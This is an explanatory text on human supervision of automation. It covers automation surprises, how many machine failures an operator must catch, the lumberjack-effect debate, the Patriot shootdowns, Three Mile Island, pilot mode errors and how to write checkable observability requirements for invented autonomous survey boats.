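The handbook table of promised and actual effects comes from the chapter *Automation surprises* (Sarter, Woods and Billings, 1997). The title refers to situations in which automation surprises a crew by what it does or fails to do. Four of the table's contrasts apply to the invented bay as follows.

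| Promise | What people experienced | In the invented bay |
|---|---|---|
| Less work | New mental work, often at the wrong time | The operator no longer steers, but has to work out why boat 3 has turned just as a ferry approaches |
| Attention on what matters | More threads to follow | A helmsman followed one boat; the operator follows four |
| Less knowledge needed | New knowledge and skills needed | The operator still has to know the traffic rules, and also what the camera software mistakes for a yacht |
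| Fewer errors | New kinds of error | Nobody drifts off a line through inattention, but the operator sends boat 2's command to boat 4 |

The last row matters most for safety. A machine may prevent many of the errors people used to make and still leave more errors in total if the operator catches too few of the machine's own failures.

### How many failures the operator has to catch

The numbers in this calculation are invented too. In 1,000 encounters with other traffic, a person steering without automation makes 6 errors. The machine fails in 10 of the same encounters, so it does worse than the person if nobody watches it. An operator who supervises it catches a share *c* of the failures in time to prevent harm, which leaves 10(1 − *c*) errors. The machine reduces errors only if

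10(1 − *c*) < 6, so *c* > 0.4.

The operator therefore has to catch more than four failures in ten. If they catch nine, one error remains, far fewer than the person makes alone. If they catch two, eight remain, and the company would have fewer errors without the software. More generally, if the person makes *h* errors and the machine fails *m* times, the share of failures the operator catches, *c*, has to exceed 1 − *h*/*m*. If the machine fails 20 times, the operator has to catch more than 70 per cent of the failures. If it fails fewer than 6 times, it makes fewer errors than the person even when the operator catches nothing.

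A failure counts as caught only if the operator acts in time. The operator of boat 3 noticed the mistake but needed sixty seconds to find out why the boat had turned, which was too long to keep it off the sandbank. The display can therefore determine whether the same software is useful or worse than no automation.

The simple formula also assumes that operators never make things worse. Suppose they overrule the machine in two encounters that it was handling well and cause an error each time. The condition becomes 10(1 − *c*) + 2 < 6, so *c* must exceed 0.6. Errors may also differ in severity. If a machine failure typically does twice as much damage as a human error, and overruling the machine causes no errors, the threshold rises to 0.7.

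Improving the machine can even increase the number of errors that go uncaught. Suppose an update reduces failures from 10 to 8, but the operator now sees them so rarely that *c*, the share the operator catches, drops from 0.6 to 0.4. The number of uncaught errors then rises from 4 to 4.8. Experiments are needed to test whether operators do catch a smaller share of failures as machines take over more of the work.

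### What happens when the machine does more

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, expect that as a machine does more, people and machine together will perform better when the machine works and worse when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. For example, a surgeon with a highly automated navigation aid should work faster and more accurately than one with a simpler aid, but should have more trouble if the aid makes a mistake.

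Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A machine has a higher degree of automation if it does more within one stage of the work or also takes on later stages, such as choosing the action. Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which is +1 if two rankings agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

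| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | Result with more automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 | Better |
| Performance when people had to take over after a failure | 9 | −0.34 | Worse |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 | Lower, but not quite statistically significant |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | Lower, and only just significant |

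Situation awareness is knowing what is going on, what it means and what will happen next. It fell with more automation in five of the eleven experiments, did not change in four and rose in two. The researchers also counted some operator errors, such as following wrong advice, as signs of poor situation awareness. Tau measures how consistently two rankings agree, not how large the difference is, so nobody can convert these results into a value of *c*. But they suggest that *c* tends to fall as a machine does more.

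The trade-off was much stronger in six experiments that compared machines that help people assess a situation with machines that also help choose the action. Tau rose to +0.68 for routine performance and fell to −0.90 for performance after a failure. The −0.90 figure seems to come from only two of the six experiments, judging by the results listed for each. The researchers recommend keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a badly handled takeover would have serious consequences.

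An experiment in *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) supports this advice. When the computer found and identified targets but the pilot kept control of weapon release, pilots responded faster on a monitoring task than under full automation. In the invented bay, an equivalent boat would show how close a ferry will pass and let the operator choose the turn. The operator would probably know the traffic better, but might not manage four such boats in a busy hour.

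### The dispute over realistic work

Jamieson and Skraaning based their 2018 criticism of levels of automation partly on the four experiments that did not use students. During routine work, more automation helped airline pilots, hurt military personnel routing drones, and made no difference in the other two experiments.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) analysed an experiment with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear plant. The crews carried out test procedures on the plant's pressure relief valves, both by hand and with a computerised system that helped them at three degrees of automation. In each scenario a valve failed to close. They report that situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, whereas the lumberjack prediction was that it would fall. The expected effects on workload and on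 performance after a failure did not appear.

Wickens and colleagues made five objections:

- The valve failed, but the procedure system did not. A working aid may well help a crew handle a broken valve, whereas the lumberjack effect concerns an aid that fails or gives wrong advice.
- The test of situation awareness asked operators which plant measurements were important, not what their current values were. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.
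- The crews themselves reported more trouble staying in the loop as automation increased, and the original paper gave this little weight.
- Only eight crews took part, so the experiment may have been too small to detect a real difference.
- The experiment had no measure of routine performance, so it could not test both halves of the trade-off.

Jamieson and Skraaning answered all five objections in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and still concluded that evidence for the lumberjack effect in complex work is lacking. They addressed the objection about size by adding data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments, and again found no effect on response time or task performance.

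The objection about the valve is correct in theory, but it makes the experiment more interesting to a designer, because serious trouble often starts in the equipment beneath the automation, as it did when the China Airlines 747 lost power in one engine. On this evidence, a procedure aid that keeps working need not make a trained crew worse at handling such a fault. The experiment provides no evidence about an aid that is itself wrong, like boat 3 when it turns away from glare. Each crew also met a stuck valve in all four of its scenarios, so the results provide little evidence about how people respond to the first failure in months.

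A designer of survey boats cannot safely take *c* from either body of evidence. The students had little training, while the plant crews had far more expertise than most operators and dealt with a different kind of failure. The company would have to measure *c* with its own operators and boats, using failures the operators do not expect.

### Changing the division of work during the job

Some designers try to avoid the trade-off with adaptive automation, which moves work between person and machine during the job. The system may switch in response to an event, a drop in performance or signs that the operator is overloaded. In adaptable automation, the operator decides when to switch.

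Jessica Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled 35 studies of both kinds and found moderate benefits, measured as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups in standard deviations. Adaptive automation improved task performance by about 0.35, reduced workload by about 0.50 and improved safety by about 0.30 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.05 to 0.55). The safety category includes situation awareness and recovery from failures. Switches based on the operator's state worked best, and those based on poor performance worked least well. According to Johnson, an operator who has made a small error may resent a machine that immediately takes over.

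These figures deserve little confidence. Johnson compares adaptive automation with a mixture of fixed automation and manual work, so part of the gain may come from having any automation at all. She doesn't list the 35 studies or report the measures of disagreement between them that she said she would in her methods section. Her references omit two studies she cites for the effect on workload. Two links in the reference list carry a ChatGPT tag, although this may mean only that she used it to look them up. The paper is a reasonable source of ideas about when to switch, but not of numbers for a design decision.

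Adaptation also adds a function to the list, because somebody has to notice each switch. Suppose the example boats hand traffic avoidance back to the operator whenever the bay is quiet, to keep the operator in practice. If the operator misses the switch on boat 1, nobody is keeping it clear of traffic. Johnson reports from the literature that people may fail to take over because they expect the automation to act. Only two of her studies tested whether people could still do the work by hand afterwards. One found no difference from fixed automation and the other found a slight decline, so the benefit for practice is still mostly unproven.

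### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is a ground-based weapon that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, US Patriot units fired in eleven engagements and successfully engaged ballistic missiles in nine. In the other two, the system misclassified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, the kind that attacks radars, and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Patriot units destroyed both aircraft and killed three aircrew.

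Hoffman and colleagues describe how the crew's job had changed before this happened. The Army at first chose not to use Patriot in automatic mode because the weapon was so lethal. But a ballistic missile arrives too fast for a person to control each step, so defending against one required the automatic mode. The crew became supervisors who monitored the software as it ran an engagement, responded to its prompts and overrode it if its logic was wrong. The Army did not adapt its operating concepts or its training to this new job.

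Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory to investigate because he was worried about a lack of vigilance among crews and their "unwarranted trust in automation". The laboratory's team traced the problem to earlier decisions by developers, trainers and commanders rather than to the crews. Tests going back to the 1980s had shown that the system could misclassify what it tracked. Software upgrades had not solved this, and the crews' training and procedures did not cover it. Commanders emphasised quick reactions and trust in the system, whose recommendations the Army discouraged crews from questioning. The Army also tended to staff these posts with its least experienced people and soon moved them to other jobs.

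A list of functions would have made the crew responsible for noticing when the system misclassified an aircraft, but the Army didn't give them the knowledge, training or permission to do it. Hoffman and colleagues don't report how many wrong classifications crews rejected, so we cannot calculate *c*, but withholding each of these would have lowered it. The division of work also depended on classification, which was known to fail. Letting the software run the engagement makes sense against a ballistic missile, but only if the software can tell one from an F/A-18.

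People could not have stopped the ballistic missiles manually, so the case does not show that the Army should have kept Patriot under manual control. The system may well have been useful overall, and better-prepared crews might have avoided the two shootdowns without losing that benefit. Hoffman and colleagues report that an Army board of inquiry came to a similar view. The board considered Patriot too lethal for crews with limited training and criticised the emphasis on rote drills over judgement. Hoffman and colleagues' account is not fully independent, since Hawley works at the laboratory whose findings it reports and Bradshaw co-wrote the essay on myths that the account uses the case to support.

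After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army reduced both the experience and the training of Patriot crews. An officer told the laboratory that the Army had thought automation made well-trained crews unnecessary. The laboratory recommended training crews to a much higher standard, and a trial in which experts taught difficult cases to an operational unit gave positive results. But reaching even a basic professional level takes several years of full-time work, and the Army's personnel system rarely leaves people in one post that long.

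Bainbridge warned of this mistake in 1983. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) summarises her argument that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution becomes, and that unskilled people cannot supervise automation because they don't know what to look for. A fair comparison of Patriot with and without automation would therefore have counted several years of training for each crew member as a cost of the automation, but the Army counted a saving.

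## Turning the principles into requirements that can be checked

Making the operator responsible for catching the machine's mistakes achieves little unless the supplier builds a display that shows those mistakes. The company that orders the boats therefore has to put its needs into requirements, which are statements of what a product must do. If the contract contained the requirement "The system shall be observable," the supplier of boat 3, whose label changes from LINE to AUTO when the boat turns, could claim that its display complies, and the company could not prove otherwise. A requirement is checkable only if two people who test the same product would agree on whether it passes.

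Researchers have published two procedures for turning general principles into requirements for a particular system. The one from MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, starts with interviews with people who know the work. Coactive design, developed by critics of levels of autonomy, starts with a table of what each person and machine can do.

### Interviews with people who know the work

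McDermott, Walker and colleagues (2017) at MITRE thought that designers of military systems had plenty of research on human-machine teams but hardly used it. *Quenching the Thirst for Human-Machine Teaming Guidance* describes how they screened seventy-six papers, summarised thirty-nine and sorted the advice into ten themes, including observability, predictability, directability and calibrated trust. They then reworded the advice as general requirements, each labelled with the number of its source paper.

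*Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) explains how to adapt these general requirements to one system. The team interviews at least three to five experts in each role, for ninety minutes each. In the first half hour, the interviewer describes the planned machine and asks about the hardest parts of the job and the automation already in use. The remaining hour is for questions about the themes. Two questions work especially well for observability: what the expert would want the automation to report while it works, and whether the expert can describe a time when a system's behaviour was confusing. The interviewer keeps asking for actual incidents, because experts often answer in general terms to avoid boring their listener.

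The team then codes the notes by labelling each statement with the themes it concerns, ideally no more than two or three. For example, if a boat operator says, "When it turns, I never know if it's seen something or if it's just the sun," the team might code this under observability and calibrated trust.

The team writes requirements or user stories from the coded statements. A user story states who the user is, what they want and why. In MITRE's example for an Army planning tool, a planner wants to see projected fuel use and its uncertainty in order to plan resupply. User stories preserve the reason for a request, while requirements are more precise and easier to evaluate. The team can start from the interviews and group similar statements, or start from a general requirement and use the interviews to make it specific. For an autonomous telescope, the general requirement that operators can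 redirect the automation's tasks becomes two specific ones: operators can change the scan pattern, and they can intervene if the telescope starts to close its dome.

The general requirements for observability fall into three groups.

| Group | What the operator should learn | Example from MITRE |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | How reliable the automation is, why it made an error, how it has performed in particular conditions | A targeting system is 98 per cent accurate in dry weather and 93 per cent in rain |
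| Current activity | Its goals, actions, progress and difficulties, and the reasoning behind its actions | The telescope closes its dome and reports that the wind is high and likely to stay high |
| Intentions | What it intends to do, what it can do in different situations, what it predicts and how uncertain the prediction is | The planning tool projects fuel use and gives the uncertainty |

Another of MITRE's examples is a system that pulls an aircraft up just before it would hit the ground. Two chevrons on the pilot's display move towards each other and touch when the system takes over, so the pilot can see without reading anything how soon it will act.

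The groups overlap, and several of their items concern whether the operator understands the machine rather than whether the operator can see what it is doing. A company that wants separate requirements for understanding and observability has to re-sort the items.

The team also shouldn't copy the whole list into a contract. McDermott and colleagues warn that the general requirements may contradict one another, because no single system is supposed to meet them all. For example, their list tells designers to keep automation subordinate to the operator at all times, which makes sense for a planning tool. It also tells them to consider giving automation final authority over some time-critical decisions, which makes sense for the system that pulls up the aircraft. Many of the requirements also combine several demands in one sentence, so a product could meet only part of one. The team has to choose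 the parts that apply and write a separate requirement for each.

### A table of who can do what

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) starts from interdependence, the ways people and machines rely on each other in a shared task. A dependency is "hard" if one party cannot do its part without the other, and "soft" if the other's help is optional but would make the work faster or more reliable, as when someone mentions that it has started to rain.

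Interdependence analysis begins by breaking the task into parts and listing the knowledge, abilities and resources each part requires. The team then rates the party that performs each part. Green means the performer can do the part, yellow means it is not fully reliable, orange means it has some but not enough of the capacity, and red means it has none. The team also rates whoever might support the performer, using the same colours with different meanings. For a supporter, green means help would improve efficiency, yellow means help would improve reliability, orange means the performer needs the help, and red means no help is possible.

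Here is a small table for one boat avoiding a ferry. Like the boats and all their numbers, the ratings are invented.

| Part of the task | Boat performs | Operator supports | What follows for the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the ferry | Yellow: sometimes takes glare for a vessel | Yellow: can compare the camera and radar pictures | Observable: each detection, with its picture. Directable: the operator can dismiss a false one |
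| Predict how close it will pass | Green | Red: cannot improve the calculation | No support needed |
| Choose a turn | Yellow: a sandbank is missing from its chart | Yellow: knows where the sandbank is | Observable: the planned track and its cause. Predictable: the boat always announces a turn thirty seconds ahead. Directable: the operator can change the track |
| Check the new track for floating nets | Red: cannot detect them | Orange: can look for them in the camera picture | Observable: the camera picture along the new track. Directable: the operator can cancel the turn |
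| Steer the turn | Green | Red: the radio link adds five seconds | No support needed |
| Return to the line | Green | Green: can assign a nearer line | Observable: the expected time of return. Directable: the operator can assign another line |

The row about nets is the most useful because it shows that every turn depends on the operator to look for nets, even though the boat appears to avoid traffic by itself. The company has to give the operator time to look, equip the boats to detect nets, or keep the boats away from the fishing grounds. The rows where no support is possible are also useful, because the supplier needn't build controls for them. In a robotics competition, Johnson and colleagues found that an operator working with a half-second delay could do little to help a walking robot balance, so they concentrated on making the walking software reliable.

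A full analysis would repeat the ratings with the operator as performer and the boat as supporter. The team then chooses which dependencies to support and designs a feature for each. Johnson and colleagues describe this step as more of an art than a science. They do not try to make everything observable, since too much information can be as big a problem as too little. They also revisit the table after every design change. For instance, if the company later let the boats turn without notice to save time, the operator could no longer check for nets.

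### Effort, blind spots and evidence

The survey company has two roles, the operator and the technician, so MITRE's method would take six to ten interviews, or nine to fifteen hours of conversation. Coding and writing would take more time, and the method assumes specialists experienced in such interviews. Interdependence analysis needs a finished task analysis and people who know the machine well. A few engineers could probably fill in the ferry table in an afternoon, but they would have to keep updating it. Neither group of researchers reports how many hours its whole procedure took.

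The two procedures miss different problems. People who worked on the old launch can describe the nets and the sandbank, but they have never mistaken glare for a yacht, as the camera software does. The engineers know about the glare but may never have heard of the sandbank. Interviews also depend on trust. McDermott and colleagues advise interviewers to reassure people that the autonomous system will not replace them. A company that is replacing most of a launch crew's work couldn't honestly say this, and the crew might hold back what they know.

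The ferry table covers one boat, so it doesn't show that the operator has three others to watch. Neither procedure produces numbers such as time limits, so the team has to work those out itself.

There is little evidence that either procedure improves a product. Published research supports many of MITRE's individual requirements, but McDermott and colleagues do not compare systems built with and without the guide. They tried out a structured review on a finished prototype, but such a review can find a design's strengths and weaknesses without showing that the interviews improved it.

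Coactive design has a better record because its developers used it in competition. In 2013, twenty-six teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot in a disaster setting for the Virtual Robotics Challenge, held by the US defence research agency DARPA. The robot had to cross rough ground, drive a vehicle, and connect a hose and open its valve. Johnson and colleagues' team, from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), won with 52 of 60 points, ahead of the runner-up's 39.

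The team's work on the hose task is more informative than the score. The team first automated the grasp by replaying a script recorded from a successful attempt. This often failed, because the robot couldn't verify its own grasp and the operator had no chance to check it. The team then let the operator step through the script and preview each action, but any failure still meant abandoning the script and recording a new one. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step.

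In the competition's five hose runs, the operator used fifty scripts, an average of ten per run. Half of them ran without intervention. Eight failed even with the operator's help, and the team recovered from all eight failures. If a run needed ten scripts and each worked 84 per cent of the time, independently of the others, only 0.84¹⁰, or about 17 per cent, of runs would succeed without recovery.

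A requirement based on average use would have missed the operator's need to control the arm's joints individually. The operator gave 99 per cent of the arm commands by dragging a virtual arm on the screen. Only the remaining 1 per cent needed single-joint control, but Johnson and colleagues report that three of the five runs would have failed without it.

This is good evidence that letting an operator see and correct a robot's next step helps, but weaker evidence for the table as a way of discovering this. The teams differed in their engineers, software and methods, and Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that a creative designer could have invented the same features without coactive design. Johnson, Shrewsbury and colleagues (2017), in *Team IHMC's Lessons Learned from the DARPA Robotics Challenge*, report that the team came first or second in all three phases of the wider contest. That makes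 luck an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't separate the effect of the method from that of the people who used it. *Interdependence as a Framework for Common Ground in Joint activity*, a short paper from the method's developers, calls the approach "validated" by this contest and by earlier work with drones, but that word is too strong without a comparison.

A small company could reasonably start with the table, which costs little to make and can reveal a gap before anyone builds anything. It could then show the table to a few operators and launch crew and ask what is wrong with it.

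### What existing specifications ask for

*A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) sorts 361 requirements from fourteen standards, technical reports and papers into six categories and twenty-one subcategories. The researchers then tested the scheme on 448 requirements from nineteen other sources. All of them fitted one of the six categories, and 412 also fitted an existing subcategory. The table shows the subcategories that matter most to someone supervising a machine.

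| Subject of the requirement | First set (361) | Second set (448) |
|---|---|---|
| The machine's status | 35 | 40 |
| Reasons for its decisions or advice | 23 | 23 |
| Notice that it has changed mode, and so will respond differently | 10 | 6 |
| Overriding it or shutting it down | 11 | 4 |
| Recovering from a failure | 11 | 1 |
| Notice that a problem is beyond a decision aid | 3 | 0 |
| Monitoring how the person is performing | 9 | 15 |

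A designer who follows the usual pattern will therefore require the machine to show its status but may well forget to require a warning when it reaches its limits. In the bay, the company would see each boat's position and battery level but get no notice that the boats cannot detect nets.

Mavridou and colleagues conclude that specifications neglect failures, restarts and handovers. The evidence of neglect is strongest for the limits of decision aids, which both sets rarely cover. Failure recovery makes up 3 per cent of the first set and 0.2 per cent of the second, which came largely from papers at one research conference. People describing a prototype may have less reason to specify how it recovers than people writing a safety standard. The counts also do not measure importance, since an emergency stop may need only one good sentence where a display needs twenty. All the sources were in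 English, and the standards were Western. The first set includes MITRE's guide, so it is not an independent check on MITRE's themes.

The five experts who reviewed the scheme noticed that specifications cover what the robot should report to the person much more fully than what information it should have about the person. Johnson and colleagues treat observability as mutual, so they would also ask whether a boat can detect that its operator has left the desk.

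Mavridou and colleagues suggest using the subcategories as a checklist. A team assigns each draft requirement to a subcategory and then checks which subcategories are empty. This helps the team find missing subjects but not badly written requirements. The paper prints one example for each of the twenty-one subcategories. Only one example, a US aviation rule that warnings must reach at least two of the senses, contains a number. None sets a time limit or states how many operators must succeed. The examples are illustrations rather than a random sample, but they come from published standards and reports that engineers may copy.

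### Rewriting "the system shall be observable"

One way to improve a requirement is to imagine the worst display that would still meet it, then reword the requirement so that this display fails. The table shows examples for the survey boats, with invented numbers.

| Draft | A poor display that would still pass |
|---|---|
| The system shall be observable. | Boat 3's AUTO label |
| The display shall let the operator see what a boat is doing. | One that is clear while the boat follows its line and confusing when it turns |
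| When a boat leaves its line, the display shall let the operator see what it is doing. | A dot that drifts away from the line on a chart |
| When a boat leaves its line, the display shall show the manoeuvre, its cause and the expected time of return. | One that shows all three after the boat has already returned |
| When a boat leaves its line, the display shall show within 2 seconds the manoeuvre, its cause and the expected time of return. | The code "P20 C07 1412" in small type |
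| When a boat leaves its line, the display shall show within 2 seconds the manoeuvre, its cause and the expected time of return, and at least 90 per cent of trained operators shall state all three correctly within 10 seconds. | One that is clear when the operator has only that boat to watch |

Even the last draft has a loophole because it doesn't specify the test conditions. The company should add that the operator supervises all four boats during the test, does not know when a turn will come, and has completed only the company's normal training.

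The drafts contain four faults that are also common in real specifications. The most obvious is the lack of a measure. A design standard from the US Federal Aviation Administration, quoted by Mavridou and colleagues, calls for users to have "an adequate understanding" of how the automated system works. Without a measure of "adequate", a supplier and a buyer could disagree about whether a system meets the standard.

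If a requirement doesn't name a situation, a supplier can demonstrate the display on a calm morning with no traffic, when almost any display would be adequate. MITRE's interviews are a good source of situations because the interviewers ask about particular incidents.

If the requirement does not specify the user, the supplier may test the display on its own engineers, who know what C07 means because they wrote the code. Specifying "trained operators" is better, as long as the contract also describes the training.

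The last fault is specifying a feature when the company needs an outcome. MITRE's requirement that the telescope operator be able to change the scan pattern has this weakness. The first boat screen would have met a similar requirement, even though its operator could assign a new line only by typing thirty-two digits without a mistake.

Requirements should still include features as well as outcomes, as the model requirement does, because the supplier can test features before any operators are available. Features also help to explain a poor outcome. If the message takes six seconds to appear, the supplier has to fix the software. The wording, layout or training needs work if the message appears in one second but only 70 per cent of operators can state the cause.

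### Where the numbers come from

The time limits should follow from how long the operator has to act. In the sandbank example, the operator had thirty-five seconds to notice the turn, understand it and decide to stop the boat. If the message appears within two seconds and the operator can explain it ten seconds later, twenty-three seconds remain to check the camera picture and decide.

This works only if the ten seconds start when the message appears. If they start when the operator looks at it, the time needed to notice the message must be added. The operator of boat 4 took twenty seconds to notice a turn, and a similar delay would leave three seconds for the decision. The contract should therefore state when the ten seconds start.

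The 90 per cent can be checked against the share of failures that the operator must catch for the boats to reduce errors, which was more than 40 per cent in the earlier calculation. Suppose 90 per cent of operators understand the message in time, 80 per cent of those recognise a wrong turn as wrong, and 80 per cent of those stop the boat in time. Together they catch

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.58,

or 58 per cent of the failures, which is enough. If only 60 per cent understood the message, they would catch 38 per cent, and the company would have fewer errors without the software. If the boats failed twice as often, the operators would have to catch more than 70 per cent. Even a perfectly clear message would then yield only 64 per cent, so the company would need better boats, or operators who are quicker to recognise and stop a wrong turn. The number of operators to test is a separate statistical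 question.

The contract also has to define "correctly". Suppose boat 3 mistakes glare for a yacht and the display shows "yacht ahead". An operator who repeats this has correctly stated the boat's reason, so the display passes even though there is no yacht. The model requirement therefore tests whether the machine is observable, but not whether the operator understands it well enough to doubt it. The other qualities need their own requirements, and the company might start with these invented drafts.

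| Quality | Draft requirement |
|---|---|
| Usable | While supervising four boats, at least 95 per cent of trained operators shall give a boat a new line within 15 seconds, without a use error |
| Useful | A complete survey of the bay shall take fewer than 100 person-hours, including launch, recovery, repairs and filling gaps in the map |
| Understandable | Shown twenty situations, including floating nets and low sun, at least 90 per cent of trained operators shall correctly identify at least eighteen as within or beyond the boats' abilities |
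| Directable | When the operator gives the stop command at survey speed, the boat shall stop within 45 seconds, including the radio delay |

The old launch needed 120 person-hours for the same survey, so meeting the limit of 100 would save at least 20. But the supplier can't guarantee this alone, because the total also depends on how the company staffs the shore station and how many gaps it will accept in the map.

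## Showing what the machine is doing and will do next

Under the model requirement, the supplier must show what manoeuvre a survey boat is making when it leaves its line, why it is making it and when it is expected to return. This would not have helped with the rope on boat 2's propeller shaft, because boat 2 never left its line. Operators need a few more kinds of information, listed here with invented messages for the boats.

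| What to show | Message on the boat screen | Mistake it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Actual state beside commanded state | "Stop sent 10:14:05. Speed still 1.8 m/s" | Assuming that the boat has stopped because the operator pressed stop |
| Active mode and what triggered it | "Avoiding traffic since 10:12, radar contact" | Giving a command that works only in another mode |
| Progress | "Line 14 of 72, 9 minutes behind plan" | Overlooking a boat that works correctly but too slowly |
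| Next action | "Turns north in 40 seconds" | Learning of a turn too late to prevent it |
| Nearness to a limit | "Rudder 28° of 35°, up 1° a minute" | Trusting a boat that is about to run out of rudder |

The message about the rudder needs all three of its numbers. An operator who reads only "rudder 28°" has to remember that the boat normally needs about 3° and that the rudder can't go past 35°. With the limit and the rate of change, the display can also give the time left, which at 1° per minute is (35 − 28)/1 = 7 minutes. This estimate assumes that the rope tightens steadily, and the rudder could reach its limit sooner if it doesn't. But stopping a boat takes forty-five seconds including the radio delay, so the operator would probably have enough time even if the estimate is poor.

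### The valve light at Three Mile Island

The most famous case of a display that showed a command instead of a state comes from the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979, water stopped flowing to the plant's steam generators. The reactor's cooling water heated up and expanded, and the pressure rose until a relief valve opened, as designed. The pressure then fell, but the valve stayed open and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

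The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that a valve's indicator light in the control room showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve. The operators took the light to mean that the valve had closed, and they did not heed other indications that it hadn't. The Commission also reports that the light was added because the same valve had stuck open a year earlier. So the people who added it knew that operators needed to see when the valve was stuck open, but they still connected the light to the signal.

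The water level in the pressurizer, a tank that regulates the pressure of the cooling water, also misled the operators. By training and habit, they tried to keep the water in this tank at a set level, and they worried that the whole system was filling up. They therefore cut the emergency injection of water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, which left much of the reactor core uncovered. The President's Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage if they had left the injection alone, even with the relief valve stuck open. The level in the tank was a poor measure of the amount of water around the core while water was escaping through the valve on top of the tank.

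A similar incident had already happened in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, a plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. A relief valve stuck open, the level in the tank rose while the pressure fell, and the operators wrongly interfered with the injection. The incident had no serious consequences because they closed a backup valve after about twenty minutes and the reactor was running at only 9 per cent power. The manufacturer and the regulator both investigated, but neither told other plants what the operators should have done.

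A better indicator would use a sensor on the valve or in the pipe behind it. Since sensors also fail, the display should show the command too. If it shows "close commanded, valve open", the operator knows that either the valve or its sensor is faulty and can check a third reading, such as the pipe's temperature. A reader commenting on Devanney's nuclear power blog claims, citing an official inquiry, that operators at the Beznau plant in Switzerland recognised a stuck relief valve in about three minutes because they had a true position indicator. The comment is a weak source, and the two crews may have differed in other ways.

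Besides the light, the commission blamed poor training, an emergency procedure that left out the danger of an open valve, and the placement of important indicators on the back of the control panel. The architect-engineer had never systematically checked how well the control room would work in a serious accident. A data recorder left over from the plant's start-up preserved a large amount of information that investigators later found useful.

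### Modes that surprise pilots

A valve has only two states that matter to an operator, but an airliner's automatic flight system has many modes and responds differently to the same input or event in each. The magazine AeroSafety World (2008) quotes Boeing researchers who counted about twenty-five modes for thrust, direction and altitude on a typical airliner. The researchers also found that some pilots wrongly assume that every vertical navigation mode takes its target altitudes from the flight plan.

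Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, explain how such an assumption can be dangerous. A pilot makes a mode error by doing something that would be right in one mode while the aircraft is in another. In older machines, someone had to give a command before a mode error could do any harm. Newer ones also change modes by themselves, for example when they reach a target altitude, so a pilot can get into trouble by doing nothing.

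The main accident Sarter and Woods discuss is the 1990 crash of an Airbus A320 short of the runway at Bangalore. The pilot had put the aircraft into its "open descent" mode, in which the engines idle, the aircraft keeps its speed by pointing its nose down, and the computer ignores any altitude limits in the flight plan. One of the three ways to enter this mode is indirect: the pilot selects a lower altitude while the aircraft is within 200 feet of its previous target. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot didn't know he was so close to the target, so he had no reason to expect or look for a mode change. The crew noticed the change ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

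Two modes can also look too similar. On one airliner, pilots set the rate of descent and the angle of descent on the same small display, where 2,500 feet a minute and 2.5 degrees look almost alike. At 140 knots, a descent of 2.5 degrees loses about 620 feet a minute, so a pilot who confuses the two may come down four times as fast as intended. Johnson and Pritchett (2007), in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, tested whether airline pilots would notice this kind of wrong mode. During a simulated approach, an experimenter switched on the vertical speed mode, and the aircraft sank below its intended path. Ten of the twelve pilots failed to detect the high rate of descent before the aircraft was well off the path. Because the experimenter selected the wrong mode, the result doesn't show how often pilots make that error themselves.

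Sarter and Woods wrote to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline to find out what surprised them in ordinary service, and 135 replied. About two-thirds agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45 per cent agreed that it had modes and features they didn't understand. Twenty-eight reports described mode changes that nobody had commanded. Most often, a pilot had selected a rate of climb or descent that took the airspeed out of its target range, so the computer stopped following the selected rate and switched to another mode.

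In one incident, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, but the crew did not change the cruising altitude in the computer. The aircraft then flew past the point where its display showed the descent would begin, while its speed dropped from 280 to 190 knots. When the crew started the descent themselves, the computer used an excessive rate of 6,000 feet a minute to get back to the planned path. This set off an alert at air traffic control.

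Only 15 per cent of the pilots replied, and those who had a surprise to report may have been more likely to answer. The survey is therefore better evidence of what kinds of surprise occur than of how common they are.

### Twenty pilots in a simulator

Sarter and Woods turned these reports into test situations for an hour-long simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Of the twenty pilots who took part, fourteen had flown the 737-300 in service, for about a thousand hours on average, and six were finishing their training on it. Fewer than six had trouble with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route. The pilots did much worse when the researchers asked about unusual situations.

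| Question | Answers from the 20 pilots |
|---|---|
| How would you abort a takeoff at 40 knots with the automatic throttle on? | 4 would disconnect the automatic throttle, as they should; 16 left this step out |
| Which two mode labels will appear during the takeoff roll? | 5 expected both, 12 only one, 3 neither |
| How would you leave the automatic approach mode to avoid traffic? | 3 knew all three ways, 7 knew none; 14 suggested something that wouldn't work |
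| At what altitude does the go-around mode become available? | 5 knew |

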